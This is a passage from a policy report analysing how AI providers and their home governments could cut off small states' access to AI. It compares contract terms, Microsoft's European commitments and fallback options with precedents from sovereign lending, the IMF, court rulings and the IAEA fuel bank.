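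CDB's best-documented use of a clause was in Argentina. In March 2016 a new government wanted to cancel two dams in Patagonia on environmental grounds. Chinese banks were financing the dams with a $4.7 billion loan. CDB threatened to cancel a separate $2 billion railway loan, using a clause that linked the two, and the government quickly reversed course. Nobody had to test the clause in court. The clause raised L, Argentina's loss from a break, by putting the railway loan at risk as well as the dams.

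CDB also invoked confidentiality against Ecuador after journalists released a video revealing the terms of an oil-backed loan. It asked the government to investigate the leak and hinted that future loans might depend on the response. Other lenders have used similar terms with less success. In 2006 the World Bank froze a London account that held Chad's oil revenue after Chad changed its law on spending the money. The two sides settled within the year, and a later review judged the arrangement ineffective at controlling policy. A clause in Russia's 2013 loan to Ukraine appeared to let Russia demand early repayment because Ukraine owed money to the Russian gas company Gazprom, but Russia never used it.

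### What AI providers' standard terms allow

AI providers' terms give the provider several ways to stop service, but they contain no diplomatic clause and no "no Paris Club" clause. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with two versions of OpenAI's services agreement. One is the May 2025 version, which OpenAI replaced on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. The other is the version OpenAI offers to US government buyers, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026.

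| | Anthropic, standard | OpenAI, standard (May 2025) | OpenAI, US government (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider end the contract without a breach? | Yes, with 30 days' notice | Not during the agreed term, except in insolvency or some copyright and patent disputes | Any termination is subject to the government's disputes process |
| When can it suspend service? | Legal prohibition, breach, security risk, higher costs, or loss of its own supplier | Legal requirement, breach, unpaid bills or security emergency | Legal requirement or security emergency; suspension for a breach is subject to the disputes process |
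| How can it change the terms? | 30 days after posting, or at once if the law changes | 30 days' notice of material changes; signed orders mostly keep the old terms | Material changes need both signatures |
| Whose law applies? | Irish law for most of Europe, otherwise Californian | The same | US federal law |
| Who decides disputes? | An arbitrator in Dublin or San Francisco | An arbitrator, in San Francisco if the parties meet and agree on nowhere else | US government contract procedures |
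| What is the most it can owe? | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | The same, with further exceptions such as fraud |

Every version of the clause lets the provider suspend service when the law requires it. This normally protects a company from having to choose between its customer and its government, but it also lets the home government interrupt the service without putting the provider in breach of contract. China can influence a Chinese bank as its owner. The United States does not own Anthropic or OpenAI but can get a similar result by issuing an order.

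Anthropic's right to suspend a customer when serving it would materially increase Anthropic's costs could directly affect a state's policy choices. Suppose the Maldives required foreign AI companies to open a local office and submit to an annual inspection. If this made its ministries much more expensive to serve, Anthropic might suspend them without waiting 30 days. Gelpern and colleagues found that stabilisation clauses in Chinese loans similarly make the borrower, in most cases, pay the cost of new regulations, but the borrower can at least keep the loan by paying.

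Anthropic may suspend all of a customer's services if any of that customer's users breaks the rules, so a government that bought Claude through one national account could lose access everywhere because of one police department's breach. This resembles a cross-default clause in a loan agreement, and separate accounts for each ministry would reduce the risk. OpenAI, by contrast, first asks the customer to suspend the offending user.

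Providers can also change who qualifies for service. Anthropic did so when it barred majority Chinese-owned companies, and both providers can revise their lists of supported countries. Either could drop a small country this way, although that would attract more attention than ending a single contract.

Under OpenAI's terms, the customer is solely responsible for complying with export controls and sanctions, and promises that none of its users is on a US restricted list. A court or ministry could break that promise through no action of its own if the US government sanctioned one of its officials, as happened to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor.

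OpenAI's agreement also bars either side from making public statements about the relationship without written permission. An Estonian minister who accepted this clause would find it harder to threaten OpenAI with a public dispute. The version for US government buyers contains the same restriction but allows for freedom-of-information law.

### What a memorandum adds

Ministers often announce an AI partnership by signing a memorandum of understanding, which usually promises cooperation without creating legal duties. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* describes itself as "voluntary, not legally binding" and does not affect binding contracts or future purchasing decisions.

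Greece's memorandum appears to have the same status. OpenAI lists Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis among its signatories, which gave it political weight, but a commentary from Manchester Metropolitan University describes it as not legally binding. If that is right, neither Greece nor OpenAI could use it to make the other continue the school pilot. The schools' legal protection would come from any underlying service contract, so a government that wants assured access should put the promise there.

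### Protection against the provider's own decision

A notice period reduces the harm of a cutoff by giving the customer time to switch. In Keohane and Nye's terms, it lowers sensitivity but not vulnerability. Thirty days might be enough for an Estonian school to move its pupils to Gemini, but a tax office that had built years of software around one model would need far longer. The Israeli unit had about seven weeks' warning from press reports, which seems to have been enough.

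Capped damages may not deter a provider from breaking the contract. Suppose a ministry pays Anthropic $50,000 a month, and replacing the service would cost $2 million. If Anthropic gives 30 days' notice, it owes nothing, because the contract allows it to leave. If it stops overnight without any legal reason, it owes at most $600,000, and the ministry cannot claim the cost of a replacement. That sum would do little to deter a provider that stood to gain tens of millions from defeating a law. OpenAI's exception for wilful misconduct is better for the customer, since it might cover a deliberate and unjustified cutoff.

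Arbitration puts a dispute before an arbitrator who works for neither side. For Estonia or Greece, a hearing in Dublin under Irish law is reasonably neutral, but the Maldives would have to bring its case against Anthropic in San Francisco. Arbitration is also slow, since the customer must first try to settle for 45 days under Anthropic's terms or 60 under OpenAI's May 2025 terms. Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime. OpenAI's exception covers only orders to stop misuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property, which mainly helps OpenAI.

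A duty to continue service during a dispute would help most ministries more than damages would. While a dispute with a US government buyer is pending, OpenAI must "proceed diligently with performance", and it may not materially reduce the service without an official's consent. OpenAI therefore could not easily put an agency under immediate pressure by alleging a breach of its usage policy. The US government got these terms partly because its purchasing rules require them and partly because it is a huge customer. A small state has less bargaining power, but it could at least ask for wording that OpenAI has already accepted.

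### Escrow and the right to keep running a model

Under a software escrow agreement, the supplier deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if a specified event occurs, usually the supplier's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the product. A state worried about political pressure would have to add withdrawal of service as a release event.

An escrow deposit for an AI model would have to include the weights as well as the software that runs them. The state would also need enough chips and skilled staff to run the system. A provider has good reason to refuse, because a leak of the weights would expose its most valuable product. No government is publicly known to have obtained a closed frontier model from escrow after losing access.

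A simpler arrangement is for the provider to install the product on the state's own machines and grant a permanent right to use it. Standard terms can instead let the provider end that right. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the licence for software that customers install on their own systems ends with the contract or whenever OpenAI gives written notice. The customer must then delete every copy. OpenAI could not enforce this remotely, but a ministry that kept using the software would be breaking its contract and would probably get no updates.

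Any component under an open-source licence is an exception, because the rights in that licence override OpenAI's restrictions. Many open-weight models come with licences that the developer cannot revoke at will, but some licences let the developer end them if the user breaks a condition. A state choosing a model for an essential service should therefore check the licence's termination terms.

### Microsoft's promises to Europe

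Microsoft made the most ambitious public attempt to limit a supplier's leverage by contract on 30 April 2025, when its president, Brad Smith, announced a set of European commitments. European politicians were worried that the Trump administration might use American technology against them, and Microsoft had a large business to protect.

Smith promised that if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe, the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, in court if necessary. Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, which would bind the parent company and its subsidiaries. A board made up of European nationals would oversee its European data centres.

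Microsoft also prepared for losing in court. It said it would name European partners that could keep services running if a court forced Microsoft to stop. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use the code in that case. It already had local partners in France and Germany, set up to run its products in data centres under their own control. Bleu, in France, belongs to the telephone company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, and Delos, in Germany, belongs to the software company SAP.

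Unlike ordinary terms, these promises directly address orders from a home government. If they appear in a signed contract, a customer could sue Microsoft for failing to challenge an order. But Microsoft promised only to challenge orders, so it could still lose the case or comply with the order. An order stays in force during a lawsuit unless a court suspends it, and Anthropic switched off its models within hours of the June 2026 directive.

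Microsoft's willingness to sue once delayed the US government for more than four years, but could not stop it from changing the law. In 2013 US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, won in an appeals court in 2016 and kept the emails while the case continued. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data held abroad by companies under US jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court dropped the case because the new law had settled it.

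The Swiss backup has limits too. US export rules generally apply to American software and technology abroad, so the US government could try to bar the partners from using the code wherever it was stored. A partner that ignored the ban might keep a service going for a while, but it would risk American penalties and have to fix new security flaws itself. Smith mentioned code in his announcement but did not promise the weights of OpenAI's models, which power much of Microsoft's AI. The contractual promise also covers only Europe, so it does not benefit the Maldives.

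On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. He said Microsoft would resist unfounded requests but would have to comply with valid ones.

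Carniaux was answering a question about access to data, though people often cite this exchange as proof that Microsoft could not prevent a cutoff. Farrell and Newman call the first kind of leverage the panopticon effect and the second the chokepoint effect. His reasoning applies to both, because Microsoft is an American company and has to obey valid American orders. Encryption could protect the data if France alone held the keys, but it would not keep a suspended service running.

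### Which terms survive an export-control order?

The table assumes that the US government has lawfully ordered the provider not to supply a particular foreign state, and that the provider obeys. A Chinese provider would be in much the same position if Beijing issued a similar order.

| Term | If the provider decides to stop | If its home government orders it to stop | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
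| Notice period | Gives time to switch | Fails, because the provider may stop at once | Anthropic gave no advance notice in June 2026 |
| Duty to continue during a dispute | Keeps the service on | Fails | No publicly known case with a foreign state |
| Damages | Small | Probably none | No publicly known award to a state over an AI cutoff |
| Neutral arbitration or a local court | May win money or an urgent order | Cannot cancel the order | Microsoft restored Nayara's service before an Indian court ruled |
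| Promise to contest an order | Irrelevant | May delay or overturn it | None known under the 2025 commitments |
| Escrow | Works if withdrawal triggers release | Doubtful, because the order could forbid release | None known for a frontier model |
| Operation by a local company | Works if the company has a lasting licence and holds the credentials | Existing systems may run for a time without updates | Bleu and Delos have not publicly faced a cutoff |
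| Permanent right to run an installed closed model | Works | The copy may run, but the order could make using it unlawful under US law | None known |
| Published weights under an irrevocable licence | Works | The state's existing copy keeps running | No developer is known to have recalled one |

A customer is unlikely to win damages after a government order because both companies' terms excuse failures beyond their control, and OpenAI's list "governmental action" among them. Anthropic's terms also rule out liability for any suspension they allow. The customer bears the loss even if it did nothing to provoke the order. Legion LegalTech, the American company that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, sued the government instead of Anthropic. A ministry in another country would find it harder to bring such a case and might not want to argue about its national security in an American court.

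Gelpern and colleagues explain that under the Loan Market Association's standard loan contract, a bank that can no longer lawfully lend can transfer the loan to another bank that may lawfully hold it. Similarly, if an order made it unlawful for an AI provider to serve a customer, their contract could require the provider to hand the service to a local operator that the order does not bind. This might have helped Nayara, since the EU sanctions that worried Microsoft did not apply to Indian companies. It would do little against a US order that covered the model itself, because the local operator would still be using American technology.

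Contract terms therefore protect a small state mainly from its provider. Pfizer's vaccine contracts show that a desperate government may not get even that protection, so a state is better off asking for a longer notice period or a duty to continue service before its ministries depend on the provider. To cope with a US government order cutting off the service, the state would need a working copy of another model and the staff and machines to run it.

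## Which laws, institutions and fallback supplies have limited leverage?

A contract with OpenAI cannot bind the US government, so a state worried about another American order needs other protection. Borrowers and importers have relied on courts, treaties, reserves and lenders' own rules, most of which protected them less than their designers had hoped. The most useful safeguards were assets that a state could use without the supplier's permission.

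### The IMF's rules for its own lending

After the criticism of its East Asian programmes, the IMF's board adopted new *Guidelines on Conditionality* in September 2002. Under these rules, a condition should concern something the government can reasonably control, and should generally be critical to the programme's goals or to monitoring it. Conditions should normally stay within the IMF's core areas, which are budgets, monetary policy, exchange rates and the financial system. Staff can go further if they explain why. They would have had to justify the condition on Indonesia's clove monopoly, but the Guidelines would not have forbidden it.

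The Guidelines also ban cross-conditionality, so the IMF cannot make its loans depend directly on another organisation's decisions, but other lenders can still make their money depend on an IMF programme. Borrowers have little means of enforcing these limits. The Guidelines state that an IMF arrangement is not an international agreement, which leaves enforcement to the IMF's board, whose most powerful members may have wanted the condition that a borrower disputes.

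The new rules changed what the conditions covered more than how many there were. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Impact of the Streamlining Initiative* compares the four years before the IMF began cutting back conditions in 2000 with the four years after. Programmes averaged about 17 structural conditions a year in both periods. Conditions on privatisation and trade became less common, and those on taxes, public spending and banks more common. According to the office's *Main Findings and Recommendations*, more than 40 per cent of the conditions only required plans or draft laws, so it is hard to believe that all of them were critical.

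The IMF's structural conditions had influential supporters. Donor governments and the EU used them to monitor their own programmes, and some finance ministries asked for them to help win arguments at home. On the IMF's board, far more directors called for more structural conditions than for fewer. The evaluators suggested a cap of four or five a year, but most directors thought this too rigid (Kincaid 2018, *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*).

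In 2009 the IMF eased the penalty for missing a structural condition. Previously, missing one of the strictest kind stopped the next payment unless the board granted a waiver. Since then, the board has judged whether the programme as a whole is on track. Kincaid found that the average number of conditions per completed review fell from 9.3 in 2003–07 to 6.2 in 2010–17. But the IMF was completing more reviews each year, so the number per programme per year did not change. Greece's first two programmes averaged 11 conditions per review, more than half of them prior actions. In 2019 the IMF board discussed a later 30 per cent rise in structural conditions. It noted a "marked increase" but still considered the Guidelines "broadly appropriate".

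No comparable rule binds AI suppliers. The United States could ask the Maldives for a vote at the United Nations in return for access to a model, and no published standard would require it to explain what the vote had to do with AI.

### What happened after courts struck down the cuts

Courts can stop a government from carrying out a loan condition, but they cannot make the lender pay. After Portugal borrowed €78 billion from the EU and the IMF in 2011, its Constitutional Court rejected several spending cuts.

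| Court and date | What it decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese Constitutional Court, April 2013 | Rejected cuts to holiday bonuses and levies on sickness and unemployment benefits, worth about €1.3 billion | The lenders kept the deficit target and completed their review only after the government had found other savings |
| Portuguese Constitutional Court, December 2013 | Rejected a cut of about 10 per cent to many public-sector pensions | The government widened an existing levy on pensions, and the lenders kept paying |
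| Portuguese Constitutional Court, May 2014 | Rejected the latest public-sector pay cuts, from that date onwards | The programme ended without its last payment of €2.6 billion |
| Greek Council of State, June 2015 | Rejected the pension cuts of 2012, mostly for the future only | The Euro Summit required Greece to make up the full cost |
| EU Court of Justice, *Ledra Advertising*, September 2016 | Held that the European Commission must respect EU law when it negotiates loan conditions, but rejected the claim for damages | No loan terms changed, because the programme had already ended |

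The Portuguese judges objected mainly that public employees and pensioners were bearing more of the sacrifice than other people. The government could therefore raise the same money in another way, so the court changed who paid for the programme more than it changed the total. After the April 2013 ruling, the prime minister, Pedro Passos Coelho, promised savings in health, education and other services.

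The May 2014 ruling had a different result because Portugal needed the lenders less. It could borrow from private investors for ten years at about 3.5 per cent, so the government gave up the lenders' last payment instead of rushing to find new cuts. Without private borrowing, it would probably have had to find replacement cuts again, as it had in 2013.

Greece could not afford to turn money down in July 2015. Its Council of State had ruled against the 2012 pension cuts because parliament passed them without studying their combined effect on pensioners. A new law in May 2016 recalculated pensions and kept much of the saving from those cuts. In 2020, two years after the last loan programme ended, the Council ordered the government to repay pensioners for the eleven months between its ruling and the new law. The government paid about €1.4 billion.

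Depositors who lost money when Cyprus restructured two banks as part of its 2013 rescue brought the *Ledra* case. The EU Court of Justice held that the Commission must refuse to sign loan terms if it doubts that they comply with EU law, and that people harmed by such terms can claim damages. But it found that protecting the financial system justified these depositors' losses, and later claims by Cypriot depositors failed too. The ruling gives Commission lawyers a reason to object during negotiations, though such objections would rarely become public.

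Courts might constrain an AI supplier's demands more than they constrained the troika's. A lender that wants €1.3 billion in savings can accept a different cut of the same size. If the US government wants Estonia to drop a data-protection rule that EU law requires, Estonia has no equivalent concession to offer. The United States could still cut off access, but it would be punishing Estonia for refusing a demand its government had no power to meet.

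### Reserves, and a pool that nobody has used

After the 1997 financial crisis, East Asian governments built up reserves so that they would not need the IMF again. Korea had about $9 billion in usable reserves at the end of 1997 and more than $260 billion ten years later. It repaid the IMF early, in 2001, as did Thailand in 2003 and Indonesia in 2006.

In late 2008, foreign lenders again pulled money out of Korea. The country spent tens of billions of dollars from its reserves and did not go to the IMF. But it also drew about $16 billion from a swap line with the US Federal Reserve, which came without a list of reforms. The Federal Reserve offered similar lines to Brazil, Mexico and Singapore, but not to Indonesia. Korea's reserves had helped it avoid the IMF's conditions, but it still depended on Washington.

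Reserves are also expensive, because a country usually earns less on them than it pays to borrow. The economist Dani Rodrik estimated in *The Social Cost of Foreign Exchange Reserves* (2006) that holding reserves cost developing countries nearly 1 per cent of GDP a year.

Pooling should reduce this cost, since a crisis is unlikely to hit every member at once. In 2000 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, China, Japan and Korea agreed the Chiang Mai Initiative, a set of swap lines between pairs of central banks. They turned it into a single arrangement of $120 billion in 2010 and later doubled its size. Each central bank keeps its contribution until another member needs it. Small members get favourable terms. Cambodia, for example, promises $240 million and can borrow up to $1.2 billion.

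No member is known to have borrowed from the pool in a crisis. Even Laos did not use it in 2022, when it was severely short of foreign currency. One reason is that, although the region had set out to avoid the IMF's conditions, a member can borrow only 40 per cent of its limit without an IMF programme. Japan and China, the largest contributors, did not want to judge their neighbours' policies or chase repayment themselves, so they left much of that work to the IMF.

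### Could AI have a fuel bank?

A country with a nuclear power station may depend on a few foreign companies for enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries whose supply fails, about enough to fill one large reactor. It has stored the uranium at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, since 2019. Donors gave $150 million for the project, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett.

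A state can buy from the bank if it meets three criteria:

- Its supply has been disrupted, and it cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the agency's board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force that covers the fuel.

A state that buys from the uranium fuel bank pays the market price in advance and does not have to give up the right to enrich uranium itself. No state is known to have used the bank. This could mean that the bank deters suppliers from cutting anyone off, but the commercial market has also worked well enough that few countries would have qualified.

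The criteria are the most useful part of the idea for AI. They concern supply and nuclear safeguards, so the buyer's taxes and foreign policy are irrelevant. Accepting this was in the donors' interest, because a country that trusts its fuel supply has less reason to build enrichment plants that could also make bomb material. Similarly, the United States might support an AI equivalent if it made small states less likely to turn to Chinese models.

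Storage is a bigger problem, because a ministry cannot stockpile answers from a hosted model when the provider computes each one on request. It can buy credits in advance, but these are only a claim on the provider. A state can store the weights of an open model as easily as any other large file. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

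Storing an open model such as R1 is much easier than running it. R1 needs about eight of Nvidia's H200 chips just to fit in memory, and a server with eight cost roughly $350,000 in 2025. Since anyone can download an open model, an AI bank would be more useful if it held computing capacity or closed models. Developers would hesitate to deposit closed models, because a released copy can spread, unlike reactor fuel, which is used up. A neutral body could reduce that risk by running the model itself and letting eligible states query it. But the model's home government would have to agree in advance not to stop the service, and nobody has obtained such a promise for a frontier model.

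### Protection by treaty

Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps reserve copies of essential state databases, such as the land and population registers, on servers in a Luxembourg government data centre. Luxembourg treats the site much like an embassy, so its authorities may not enter or search it without Estonia's permission. Estonia wanted to keep its government running if an invasion or cyberattack disabled the data centres at home. It is not known to have had to run its government from these servers.

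Estonia's data embassy agreement with Luxembourg protects it from the host country, but not from the companies that make the hardware and software. If Estonia ran ChatGPT from the embassy, OpenAI could still end the service. With an open-weight model and its own chips there, Estonia would have a fallback that neither OpenAI nor Luxembourg could easily take away.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law adopted in 2023, is meant to protect member states from coercion by foreign governments. The EU had discussed the idea since the first Trump administration, but China's treatment of Lithuania in 2021 was the immediate reason for the proposal, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*. The European Commission investigates a complaint, and member governments decide by qualified majority whether it amounts to coercion. If it does, the EU tries to negotiate and,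 as a last resort, can impose trade, investment or other restrictions, EUbusiness explains.

The EU came close to using the law in January 2026. President Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed a US takeover of Greenland, starting at 10 per cent on 1 February and rising to 25 per cent in June. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) said it was "difficult to think of a clearer case of economic coercion" and urged the EU to be ready to respond. Trump suspended the plan on 21 January, four days after announcing it. The French Senate's *L'instrument anti-coercition, un bazooka commercial difficile à manier ?* (2026) attributes this to the opening of talks with NATO's secretary general. Fear of European retaliation may have helped, but the timing doesn't show how much. The EU had still not used the law as of 3 February, according to the law firm Houthoff's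 guide *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument* (2026).

The instrument would have been little use during the June 2026 cutoff. It applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment to force a policy choice, and Washington had made no such demand. It is also slow. The investigation and the governments' decision can take about six months, while Fable 5 was back in 19 days. The instrument would be most useful against a drawn-out threat, such as a demand that Estonia repeal a tax or lose access to its AI models. It does not cover a provider acting on its own. The Maldives has no bloc to retaliate on its behalf.

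### Keeping a fallback ready

A government has to pay for a fallback before it knows whether it will need one. Britain's AI sovereignty plan is worth £1.1 billion, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. That is far beyond a small state's budget, but the plan is also meant to do more than replace a service that fails.

A rough calculation for Estonia's schools gives a much lower figure. Suppose 1,000 students use the application at once, and each $350,000 server can answer 200 of them. The five servers needed would cost about $1.75 million, plus electricity and staff. The pilot year of AI Leap cost €4 million, so a fallback is affordable but would take a noticeable share of the budget.

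The German state of Schleswig-Holstein shows what switching involves, although it replaced office software and email, not AI. It has been moving about 30,000 public employees from Microsoft to open-source programs. In late 2025 the state expected to save about €15 million a year in licence fees, against a one-off cost of €9 million in 2026. But judges and other staff complained about delayed email during the move. Schleswig-Holstein could choose its timetable and fix problems as they arose. A ministry that lost its AI provider overnight would face them all at once, unless it had already practised on the replacement.

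The advantage of a frontier model varies with the task, and WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that only some military uses need the very best models. A country that builds its own model usually ends up further behind the frontier than if it had downloaded a foreign one. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a national supercomputer with about 4,000 advanced chips, yet it was well behind the best models available then. Switzerland gained expertise and control over the training data, but a Chinese open model would have been a more capable emergency replacement for ChatGPT.

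A second commercial supplier is cheaper to arrange. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends that governments set aside money, agree terms with alternative suppliers before they need them, and require systems that work with more than one model. Chatham House warns that this takes technical skill and that using American, European and Chinese suppliers together may make all three suspicious. It thinks hedging suits countries like Singapore and Japan, which have the resources for the extra work.

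### Negotiate for access or pool resources?

*Locked in*, published by the British think tank IPPR in November 2026, describes a dispute over what governments like Britain's should do. One camp thinks Britain cannot compete in AI and should accept its dependence and negotiate the best access it can get. The other wants Britain to rely on other countries besides the United States and to build technology that others depend on.

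IPPR leans towards the second camp, but doubts that Britain could control a chokepoint alone. It proposes that Britain manage its dependence on American models by working with other middle powers that have capabilities to contribute, so that together they become indispensable. It thinks a cutoff of critical systems is a realistic possibility, partly because, it says, the United States has asked AI companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. If the United States did ask this, the US government played at least some part in the institute's loss of early access that autumn.

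The case for negotiating is that the best models exist now and are American. Chatham House suggests that a country with something scarce to offer, such as specialised hardware, could exchange it for guaranteed long-term access. It also suggests that a country that sides with one superpower could ask for a formal agreement that guarantees access and lists the circumstances in which the supplier may suspend it. Such a list would be an improvement on June 2026, when foreign users did not know what might trigger a cutoff.

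But a guarantee helps only if the home government is willing to keep it. The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave in June. Malaysia's unratified trade agreement did not protect it from the threat of new tariffs.

Researchers at the University of Oxford want Britain to pool resources with Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and others in a consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. They also want Britain to control the computing infrastructure behind critical public services. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) proposes funding open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth to build capability that no single ally could afford.

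Airbus offers limited reassurance as a model for an AI consortium. Its aircraft contain American parts, so it needed US licences to sell to Iran. When the United States revoked those licences in 2018, Airbus had delivered only three of the 100 aircraft that Iran Air had ordered. An AI consortium that trained its models on Nvidia chips could face similar restrictions, and it would take years to produce a model close to the frontier.

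For the Maldives, whether the consortium works like CERN, which publishes its results, or like Airbus, which sells a product, matters more than the choice between pooling and negotiating. If the consortium published its model weights, every small state could keep a copy without paying for the research, and the Maldives' American supplier would have less to threaten it with. If the consortium sold access instead, the Maldives would gain a second foreign provider. That would be useful if Washington could not switch it off, but the consortium's members could attach their own conditions.
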